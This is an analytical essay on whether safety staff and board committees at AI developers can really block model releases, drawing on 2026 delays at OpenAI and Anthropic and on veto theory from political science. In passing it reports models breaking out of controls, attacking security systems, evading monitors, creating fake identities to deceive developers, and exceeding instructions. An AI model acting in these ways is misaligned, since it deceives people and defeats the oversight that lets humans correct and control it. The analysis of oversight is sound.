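Some senior people had already publicly voiced similar worries. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Staff and leaders therefore seem to agree, at least in part, that the danger is real, but the employees fear what the leaders will do when caution requires sacrifices.

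More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but they chose to talk to a reporter, and Mills does not estimate what share of the staff agrees with them. When the story appeared, the companies were still holding back the models that worried these employees most. The safety staff's warnings may have been working, or executives may have had their own reasons to wait.

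## Releases that were delayed or restricted, and who decided

AI developers do sometimes hold a model back. How much a delay reveals about the authority of safety staff depends on four questions:

1. **Who raised the concern?** If the company's own testers did, they at least had the time and access to find the problem.
2. **Who decided to wait?** A delay that a board committee orders is evidence of the committee's power. If the chief executive orders it, we learn mainly about the chief executive.
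3. **Did management resist?** If it didn't, the two sides agreed, and we can't tell which would have won.
4. **What ended the delay?** Whoever had the concern may have been satisfied, or management may simply have decided that it had waited long enough.

Zico Kolter testified that the SSC decided on two formal delays (the second question) and that he recalled no pushback (the third). His testimony does not cover the other two questions.

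### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 for two separate reasons, one of which was the Hugging Face hack. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI disclosed that pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

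The other reason was Astra, a model that was not involved in the hack. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

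Further tests strengthened the case. In one, experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, but no hints. In 29 hours it built a working attack from previously unknown flaws. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, got a less alarming result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, although it could have used that finding to argue for a lower one.

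The company kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, when it restarted the run under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

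### Who decided about Astra

The concern seems to have come from testers and security staff. OpenAI credited internal evaluations and expert assessments but did not name who drew the conclusion. A few days before the announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

OpenAI wrote that an internal safeguards report informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the protections were sufficient for launch. This is the usual procedure under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not mention the SAG in its three posts about the slowdown (7 August, 18 August and 1 September), so the group's role in the earlier pauses is unknown.

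Sam Altman publicly defended the slowdown. He wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios. He told TIME that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. It is unclear from his statements whether he proposed the pause or others had to persuade him.

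The three posts also don't mention the SSC, and neither does the system card's sentence about the launch decision. According to the TechCrunch report that Сизов translated, the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, its members must at least have allowed the release, but OpenAI has not published any decision by them. Paul Christiano, who might have pressed them hardest, joined the committee the week after the release.

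Outsiders played a smaller role. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Four private firms tried to break Astra's protections before launch, and none found a weakness that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

### Deciding that the safeguards were ready

OpenAI promised on 18 August to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but released Astra 16 days later under the 2025 version, which had anticipated an update before any model became Critical. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that the framework still did not specify the responses to a Critical rating. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its protections when it needed them.

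OpenAI can argue that it followed the framework's rule to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards, because it specified stricter controls on 7 August and allowed only the work that met them to continue. That reading is defensible, but it means that a halt lasts only until management has written and applied its own standards. A safety officer who thought the new controls too weak would have had no earlier written standard to cite against them.

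The evidence that the controls were strong enough is mixed. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face hack, that gave a model a very hard task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Monitoring was one of the protections that justified the release, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

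Less than four weeks after launch, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so the result is hard to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found it concerning, partly because Astra attacked targets it had said were real. The institute and OpenAI tested different situations, and the release may still have been reasonable. But OpenAI ended the delay based on its own, more favourable tests, before the institute had published.

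OpenAI now requires new Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them, followed by a period of restricted use. This requirement, which could outlast the delay, covers internal deployment, where a veto over release has no effect. When describing the check, OpenAI did not specify who judges the results or who can waive them.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped a second release that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

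This decision probably hurt OpenAI more than the August delay did. Jackson notes that it came just before the company's annual event for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes it less likely that the announcement was a publicity stunt.

Still, the loss was limited because OpenAI already had a strong new model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier, and it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled one. The public accounts name Jain as the person who explained the decision, but they don't identify who made it. Jackson says OpenAI seems to have made the decision unilaterally, and thinks no private company should be making it.

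### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had released Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's release to that of Mythos. OpenAI gave businesses Astra first so they could fix weaknesses in their systems before more people had a tool for finding them.

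There is no public sign that the company's trustees influenced the restriction, or that safety staff and management argued over it.

In June Anthropic widened access by releasing a safer version of Mythos to the public. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Releasing a modified model is a better way to end a delay than waiting a few months and shipping the same one, but Anthropic again judged for itself when the new version was safe enough.

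A restricted release is easier for management to accept than a halt in training, because the company can still win customers and show off what it has built. That August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause training of its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing.

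OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's staff had accidentally given its models internet access. This difference may justify the different responses. But each company's management decided for itself whether its incident called for a pause, and no outside body applied the same standard to both.

### A model that OpenAI could not take back

In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for the second time in four weeks because he wanted more time for safety tests and for reviewing high-risk areas. Anyone would be able to download and run the model, and as Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* explained, the company could not withdraw the weights once they were out. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, called the model's abilities phenomenal but said that OpenAI had a high bar for open releases.

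The delay put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, since the Chinese start-up Moonshot introduced its open model Kimi K2 the same week. But OpenAI's main products did not depend on a model it planned to give away. OpenAI released the weights that August.

### Two ways to read the delays

| Case | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Did management resist? | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
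| Astra | Apparently testers and security staff | OpenAI's leadership approved the release on the SAG's advice; nobody has said who ordered the pauses | No public sign | New safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently safety staff, after alignment tests | OpenAI, with no person named | No public sign | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Mythos | Unclear | Anthropic, with no person named | No public sign | A safer version |
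| Open-weight model | Unclear | Altman announced it | No public sign | OpenAI's decision to release it |

Considerable evidence here supports trust in the companies' safety processes. OpenAI described the Critical level years before it had such a model, then applied the label to its flagship and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. It also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra at an embarrassing moment. Helen Toner, the former director who had accused Altman of misinforming the board about safety processes, called the August pause a positive sign.

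A sceptic would reply that management made or endorsed every one of these choices. It may also have had commercial reasons to wait. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its models had hacked another company only a few weeks earlier. Rushing out a model that was even better at it would have been a large risk, since a second attack could have cost the company far more than 27 days of sales. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who thought the pause also kept researchers from leaving, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure.

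Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that voluntary pauses are enough even when they are sincere. He told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

The sceptic has the better argument about authority. These cases are good evidence that testers can find serious problems and that leaders sometimes listen, so testers have some real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. But none of the cases shows that anyone could have stopped a chief executive who had seen the same results and still wanted to launch. The GPT-6.1 Astra case comes closest, because the launch was already planned and cancelling it had an obvious downside. It would be much stronger evidence of Jain's influence if she recommended cancelling while other executives were still arguing for an October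 launch. It would be very weak evidence if Altman read the test results and cancelled the launch before she had recommended anything.

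## What a veto that is never used can show

Most model launches involve no delay, so outsiders usually have even less evidence. Suppose a committee has the authority to block any release, and after twenty releases it has blocked none. It may be powerless in practice, with management launching whatever it likes. Or product teams may fear it so much that they never submit a model it might reject. An outsider who only counts vetoes can't tell these cases apart.

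Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because presidents and legislatures also hold powers that they seldom use.

### Anticipated reactions

People adjust their behaviour to the reaction they expect from someone powerful, who may then get the desired result without acting. Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions" and gave it a chapter in his book *Man and His Government*.

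A product team may fix a dangerous model because it expects the committee to reject it, but a committee may also ask only for what it expects management to accept. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the example of a president who sends Congress only bills that most members already like. The bills all pass, but that doesn't give the president power over Congress. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's board committee met no pushback when it asked for delays, but the committee may have asked only for delays it expected management to accept.

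For Bachrach and Baratz, one side has power over another only if the two want different things and the other gives way to avoid a penalty. They imagine a sentry who points a gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. The man stops, but if he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped for an unarmed one too. A chief executive who postpones a model after a bad safety report might also have done so if safety staff had no veto. If a second man ignores the order and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force but failed to get obedience. On this view, a veto that someone has to use has already partly failed.

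They also described "nondecision-making", which keeps awkward matters from coming up for a decision. Their example comes from a study of a small town whose school administrators had serious grievances. The administrators kept quiet because they knew that the town's leaders held different values and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote. Minutes of the town's meetings would have shown no conflict. At an AI developer, a tester who thinks objecting is pointless won't file an objection, and a manager who classes a new model as a minor update may keep it from reaching the committee.

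*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticised this idea for confusing covert control with a general bias in how a community works, and for being little help in studying real cases. The criticism is partly fair, since a sceptic can always allege that someone suppressed a complaint. Bachrach and Baratz had answered that researchers can look for the grievance behind a nondecision, which is visible even though the nondecision is not. The doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI employees shared anonymously with Axios are such grievances, if the employees had not already raised them at work.

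### Overseers who rarely act

In 1979 many people in Washington thought the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had escaped Congress's control. Congress had held few hearings on the agency and seemed to know little about its work. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran pointed out that hearings would also be rare if Congress firmly controlled the agency. They called hearings a "club behind the door", which Congress would seldom need to use if the agency feared it.

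To find out which account was right, they tested whether the agency's behaviour followed its overseers' preferences. They measured those preferences using the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gave members of the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC. From 1964 to 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on lending, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher. The agency seemed to be following the subcommittee without public orders.

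The 1979 confrontation came after the subcommittee's membership had changed almost completely. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 in two years, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC was still working on cases that the previous members had encouraged. This evidence comes from a single agency, and public opinion might have influenced both the senators and the FTC before 1977. Still, the method is good because studying a change in the overseer reveals influence that counting hearings would miss.

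Something similar might work for AI developers. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board safety committee in September 2026, staff had a reason to expect harder questions. If the committee matters, the safety evidence in their submissions should have become more thorough soon after. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that same month, but nobody has publicly connected the two events, and the Hugging Face hack had already given the company good reason to be careful.

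### What presidents get for threatening a veto

The American president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), Charles Cameron used game theory and a large set of bills to study how presidents use this power against a hostile Congress. His later essay *The Presidential Veto* distinguishes the power from its use. Congress may soften a bill because the president could veto it, even if he never does. A veto usually happens because Congress has misjudged what the president will accept, or because both sides are gambling on an override vote.

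Presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but as many as 20% of very important bills when the other party controlled Congress. They also issued more than three times as many vetoes per Congress under divided government as when one party controlled both branches. We should therefore expect a safety committee that shares management's aims to block very little. A lack of vetoes is most informative about the committee's power when the two sides have reason to disagree, such as when a rival has just launched a better model.

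A simple count of vetoes also treats major and minor ones as equal. In June 1947 Harry Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the most important American labour laws of the century, and a week later he vetoed a payment to the guardian of one child. Kolter did not name the two models that his committee formally delayed, so outsiders can't tell whether they were major or minor.

In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000) took 443 bills from 1945 to 1992, noted what the president had objected to, and checked whether Congress changed those parts in the final bill. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of the bills. Congress conceded nothing on 33 of those, some of what the president wanted on 63, and all of it on 10.

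Presidents later signed 37 of the threatened bills, and Congress had changed every one of them. In 27 of those cases the president settled for less than he had asked for, so some of the threats were probably bluffs. The sample deliberately included extra vetoed bills, so these proportions don't describe all legislation. It also left out bills that never passed, so it would miss the strongest effect of a threat, when Congress drops a bill altogether.

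An AI developer could use the same method on its own reviews. For each launch, it would compare the reviewers' first objections with the model and safeguards it eventually released.

### Governors with strong and weak vetoes

The overall effect of the presidential veto is hard to measure because, as Cameron notes, every president has had one. American states allow a comparison. In six states a simple majority of legislators can override the governor's veto, so the majority that passed a budget can pass it again. The other states require three-fifths or two-thirds.

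McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan (2018), in *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success*, compared the two groups over the fiscal years 1987 to 2011. They measured the gap, in dollars per resident, between the budget each governor proposed and the one the legislature then passed. They allowed for which party controlled the legislature, how professional the legislature was, the state of the economy and the size of the previous year's gap.

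In states where overriding a veto took more than a simple majority, the final budget was $20 to $33 per resident closer to what the governor had asked for, or $96 million to $158 million for a state the size of Alabama. Because the comparison doesn't depend on how often governors used their vetoes, it is fairly direct evidence that a veto can change results just by being hard to override.

The effect is modest, though, at one or two per cent of a typical state budget, and it is uncertain. In the first version of the analysis, the estimate was about $24, with a 95% margin of error from roughly $2 to $45. The rules were also not assigned at random. States with strong vetoes may also have a tradition of strong governors, and the paper acknowledges that its statistical controls may not fully remove this difference.

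For a safety committee, the closest equivalent to the override rule is the rule on who can lift a block and how easily. If OpenAI's nonprofit board can lift a block by an ordinary vote, product teams have less reason to prepare for the safety committee's objections than if nobody could.

### Twenty releases without a veto

A short calculation shows how much a clean record should change someone's mind. Suppose a committee has real power and would block each planned release with probability q if the product team submitted its first version. The team expects this, and fixes or withdraws a share a of the bad cases beforehand. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody sees a veto in n planned releases is

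(1 − q(1 − a))ⁿ

In this example, q = 0.1 and n = 20. With a powerless committee, the chance of seeing no veto is 100%. The last column shows what a reader who began at even odds between a powerful committee and a powerless one should believe after seeing the record.

| Share of bad cases that staff fix or withdraw first | Chance of no veto in 20 releases if the committee has power | Reader's new probability that it has power |
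|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 12% | 11% |
| Half (a = 0.5) | 36% | 26% |
| Nine in ten (a = 0.9) | 82% | 45% |

If staff never anticipate the committee's objections, twenty releases without a veto are strong evidence that it is powerless. If they anticipate them nine times out of ten, the same record lowers the probability that the committee has real power only from 50% to 45%. The less weight a reader gives the record as evidence of weakness, the higher they are assuming a, the rate of anticipation, to be.

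The values of q and a affect the chance of seeing no vetoes only through the product q(1 − a). If a strict committee would block one release in ten, but staff fix nine-tenths of the bad cases first, that chance is 82%. It is the same if a lenient committee would block one release in a hundred and staff fix nothing. A record without vetoes therefore can't show whether staff are fixing problems to avoid a veto or the committee rarely objects.

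There is some reason to doubt that a is close to 1 at an AI developer. Staff can satisfy a committee in advance only if they can predict both its standards and the model's behaviour, and new models regularly surprise the people who build them. A committee with real power should therefore sometimes block something that staff expected it to approve. Staff may also come to fear an unused veto less, as Bachrach and Baratz thought that people stop believing threats that nobody carries out. On the other hand, a committee that asks questions early, as Kolter says his does, gives staff many chances to learn what it wants before the formal review.

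The calculation changes if an outsider can also see what happened before the review. With a = 0.9, twenty planned releases contain on average two bad cases, of which staff deal with 1.8 beforehand and the committee blocks 0.2. Someone who could see those early fixes and withdrawals would have an 88% chance of finding at least one sign of the committee's influence, compared with 18% for someone who sees only vetoes. (The record would have to connect each fix to the committee, because companies also repair models to please customers.)

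A visible veto isn't conclusive either, because management might cancel a weak model for its own reasons and let the committee take the credit. If a = 0.9 and there is a 10% chance of that happening at a company with a powerless committee, one announced veto raises a reader's confidence that the committee has real power from 50% to only about 65%.

### Signs of real authority

Six kinds of evidence would help outsiders tell a feared committee from a powerless one, but no large developer appears to publish any of them routinely.

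| Evidence | What would suggest real authority | What developers have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed after objections | The released version differs from the first in the way reviewers asked | Safety reports on finished models, but not the objections behind each change |
| Delays caused by requests for data | Launches wait until reviewers have their answers | Nothing regular; Kolter described some in court |
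| Recorded dissents and overrulings | Someone writes down each dispute and who won | No such list, though OpenAI's training guidelines call for internal dissent reports |
| Candidates withdrawn before review | Teams drop models that they expect to fail | Occasional announcements, such as GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Careers of objectors | Objectors stay and win promotion as often as their colleagues | No figures |
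| Drills | Reviewers catch a planted problem and the launch stops | No results |

Disputes are the most direct evidence of who decides. If reviewers objected to ten launches that management wanted, and management gave way on seven, an outsider would have a rough measure of the reviewers' power. Even a record of defeats is useful, as it was for shuttle mission STS-121, because it shows whether objections reach the person who can overrule them. A record with no disputes is hard to interpret, because the reviewers may be satisfied or may have given up objecting.

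GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of a withdrawn model, but OpenAI did not make clear whether the team withdrew it before the formal review or after a reviewer rejected it. OpenAI also chose to announce this case, and without knowing how many other candidates it considered that year, we can't tell whether cancellations are common.

What happens to objectors affects whether anyone else will object, but single cases are easy to misread. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers after OpenAI fired three safety researchers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of letting AI companies supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has seen more such cases than most people, but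 mainly from the whistleblowers' side. OpenAI denies retaliating.

A fairer test would compare everyone who had formally objected with similar colleagues, though even that would take time. If 10% of safety staff leave in an ordinary year, there is a 26% chance that at least two out of ten objectors will leave that year without any retaliation. Five departures out of ten would be very hard to explain by ordinary turnover.

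Drills avoid this wait. In a drill, someone plants a serious problem in the test results for a launch and checks whether the reviewers find it and whether their refusal stops the release. Suppose a working committee would stop 80% of such launches, while 10% would stop for some other reason if the committee were powerless. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the committee works would move to 89% if one drill stopped the launch, and to 18% if it didn't. Both shifts are much larger than the drop from 50% to 45% after twenty quiet releases. Even so, OpenAI lowered the priority of drills in its 2025 framework.

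A drill can show that reviewers read the file and that the release system enforces their decisions. Because no money is at stake, it can't show what a chief executive would do if a refusal cost the company a month of sales.

### Whether publishing the record would silence people

A developer could argue that its reviewers speak freely because their discussions are private. If they expected their words to appear in a newspaper, they might soften their objections or raise them only by telephone. The chief executive would then get worse advice, and the published record would be misleadingly reassuring. Reviewers might also raise objections just to protect themselves in case something went wrong.

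This is a good reason not to publish reviewers' memos soon after a launch, but a much weaker reason to hide the numbers. A company could report once a year how many models went to review, how many its teams withdrew first, how often reviewers objected, what changed as a result, and how often management overruled them. The people with the power to punish an objector already know who objected, so they would learn nothing new from a yearly count. Staff at large companies also know that their private messages can end up in court, as Meta's did in the New Mexico case.

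NASA's two dissenters on STS-121 explained their positions in public, which is mildly encouraging. But they were among the most senior people at the agency, and a junior tester at an AI company might find the same publicity frightening. Reports could name the executive who made each decision but not the people who advised against it.

Publishing the yearly count would also tempt companies to inflate it. Cameron describes "veto bait", bills that Congress sends to a president because it wants a veto to campaign on. A developer that wanted to look strict could similarly submit a few minor products that it expected its committee to reject. The count would therefore have to separate flagship models from small updates and show whether management had wanted to launch the models that the committee blocked.

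## Arguments against giving safety staff a veto

A committee that sincerely rejects models it should have approved could do much more damage than one that rejects a few minor products to look strict, which wastes only a little time. Critics of drug regulators have worried about such mistaken rejections for decades.

### Blame for harm but not for delay

Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that even a well-meaning official will tend to delay approving new drugs. An official who approves a drug that kills people will end up in the newspapers. An official who holds up a good drug also causes deaths, but the patients who die waiting rarely know that it could have saved them.

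A head of safety at an AI developer could face the same pressure. Suppose that delaying a model costs D, that releasing it now would do harm H with probability p, and that the delay is long enough to fix the problem. Blocking costs D for certain, while releasing costs pH on average, so blocking is right when

p > D/H

Suppose delaying a release loses 10 units of value, and releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above 1%. Someone who feels only part of one of these losses will use a different threshold.

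| Who decides | Delay cost they feel | Harm they feel | They block when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears both costs | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Safety officer who feels a tenth of the delay cost | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Executive who feels a tenth of the harm | 10 | 100 | 10% |

The officer wrongly blocks models with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, and the executive wrongly releases models with a risk between 1% and 10%. The executive's mistakes cause larger losses. Releasing a model with a 5% risk loses 50 on average, while blocking it loses 10, a difference of 40. Blocking a model with a 0.2% risk loses 10, while releasing it loses 2 on average, a difference of 8. But low-risk models may be much more common. If the company builds more than five models at 0.2% for every one at 5%, it would do better to let the careless executive decide.

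Research on drug approval suggests that regulators are too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what chance of approving a useless drug would minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. They put the best limit at 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and hard to treat, and at 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual limit of 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too loose for prostate cancer. A safety officer who applied a single risk limit to every model would also be too strict with some and too lenient with others, because D and H vary from one model to the next.

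Deadlines are one way to make reviewers take the harm of delay into account. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. AI testers already work to short deadlines, so adding more could easily make their testing worse. Letting management appeal to people who bear the consequences of both delay and unsafe release would correct the safety officer's bias toward delay without rushing the tests.

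### Stopping alone

A careful developer that stops may only let a careless one take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both would gain by cooperating but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. American developers and officials particularly fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

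On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatories, a number that later rose to 1,324, according to Willison (2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but don't yet ask anyone to slow down. They say the tools are needed because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Two obvious candidates to hold a veto signed this statement: Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's responsible scaling officer in 2024.

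Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its promise to pause training. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), the company has said that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

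Competition raises the threshold for blocking. If there is a chance r that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, blocking prevents only a fraction 1 − r of the expected harm, and the threshold becomes D/((1 − r)H). It is 2% with r = 0.5 and 10% with r = 0.9, the same as for the executive who feels only a tenth of the harm. Blocking is never worthwhile if r = 1, but r depends on the danger. It may be high for a model that helps hackers, because a rival may soon sell one that is just as useful to them. It is low when a developer's own agents might attack another company during a test, because stopping the test prevents that attack whatever rivals do.

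Competition also affects how often anyone should stop a model more than who should decide, because a pause sets the developer back equally whether the chief executive or a safety officer orders it.

Both leading developers have stopped some work unilaterally. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down unilaterally.

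*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced a six-week delay. This makes it harder to argue that any pause would ruin a company. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay doesn't show what a six-month one would cost. The delay is also not an example of staff overruling management, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it himself.

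Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an unusual check on the competition argument. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve the company's risk reports. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives the trustees something close to a veto in these cases. The check is limited because the reports appear every three to six months rather than with each launch, and because the responsible scaling officer judges how the policy applies.

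A veto might even help a company compete for staff. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that good safety practices spread because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. Safety researchers who want the power to stop a launch could put the same pressure on employers that don't offer it.

### Who answers for the decision

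Unlike directors and executives, ordinary safety researchers aren't legally responsible for running a company. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, agreed that democratic processes, rather than individual developers, should decide the pace of AI. By that standard, a veto held by a few employees seems hard to justify, since the public didn't choose them and stockholders can't vote them out.

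The objection that the public didn't choose the safety staff also applies to the chief executive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. This is a good argument for outside regulation. But until regulators can stop a launch, somebody inside the company will decide, and the lack of a public mandate is no reason to leave that decision to the person with the most to gain from going ahead.

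Company law also leaves some room for a veto. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board in charge of a corporation's business unless the law itself or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The board can delegate decisions to officers and committees, but it generally can't permanently give up its own judgement by passing a resolution, so a company that wants a lasting veto has to establish it another way, such as in its certificate of incorporation.

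| Where the veto comes from | Who can hold it | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy or board resolution | An officer or a staff committee | The board |
| A committee of the board | Directors only | The full board |
| The certificate of incorporation | People the certificate names | The board and stockholders, by amending it |
| A contract with a stockholder | People whose consent the contract requires | The parties to the contract |

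Delaware expanded companies' power to grant shareholders approval rights by contract in 2024, after a court struck down an agreement that gave an investment bank's founder such rights over much of the board's work. OpenAI's board safety committee could hold its approval right through such a contract, because the OpenAI Foundation owns shares in the company. If safety staff have a veto only under company policy, the board can remove it at its next meeting. The board therefore remains accountable for their decisions, but it may remove the veto just when it becomes inconvenient.

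Safety staff wouldn't necessarily escape legal responsibility. Senior officers of a Delaware corporation owe it the same duties of loyalty and care as its directors do. In a 2023 case about McDonald's former head of human resources, a Delaware court held that officers must also watch for serious problems in their own area. A head of safety who is a formal officer would owe these duties too.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has no duty to put profit first, so blocking a dangerous model does not conflict with one.

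### What product teams stop reporting

In *Out of the Crisis* (1982), the statistician W. Edwards Deming told manufacturers to stop depending on inspection for quality. People who expect an inspector to catch their mistakes may worry less about preventing them. If safety staff had a veto, engineers at an AI developer could likewise start treating safety as the safety staff's job.

They might also stop telling that department things. Suppose a product team finds a flaw that reviewers have a 20% chance of discovering for themselves. If the team reports it, the reviewers will block the launch with probability 50%. If the team hides it and the reviewers find it, they will certainly block the launch, and the company will punish the team. With D as the cost of a delay to the team and P as the punishment, hiding the flaw is cheaper when

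0.2(D + P) < 0.5D

The punishment therefore has to exceed 1.5D before the team gains by being honest. This is less of a problem with advisers, because the team loses little from a report that can't stop the launch.

Advisory review has a smaller advantage than it seems, because bad news can also get lost when reviewers only advise, as in the disputed edit to Google's Bard review.

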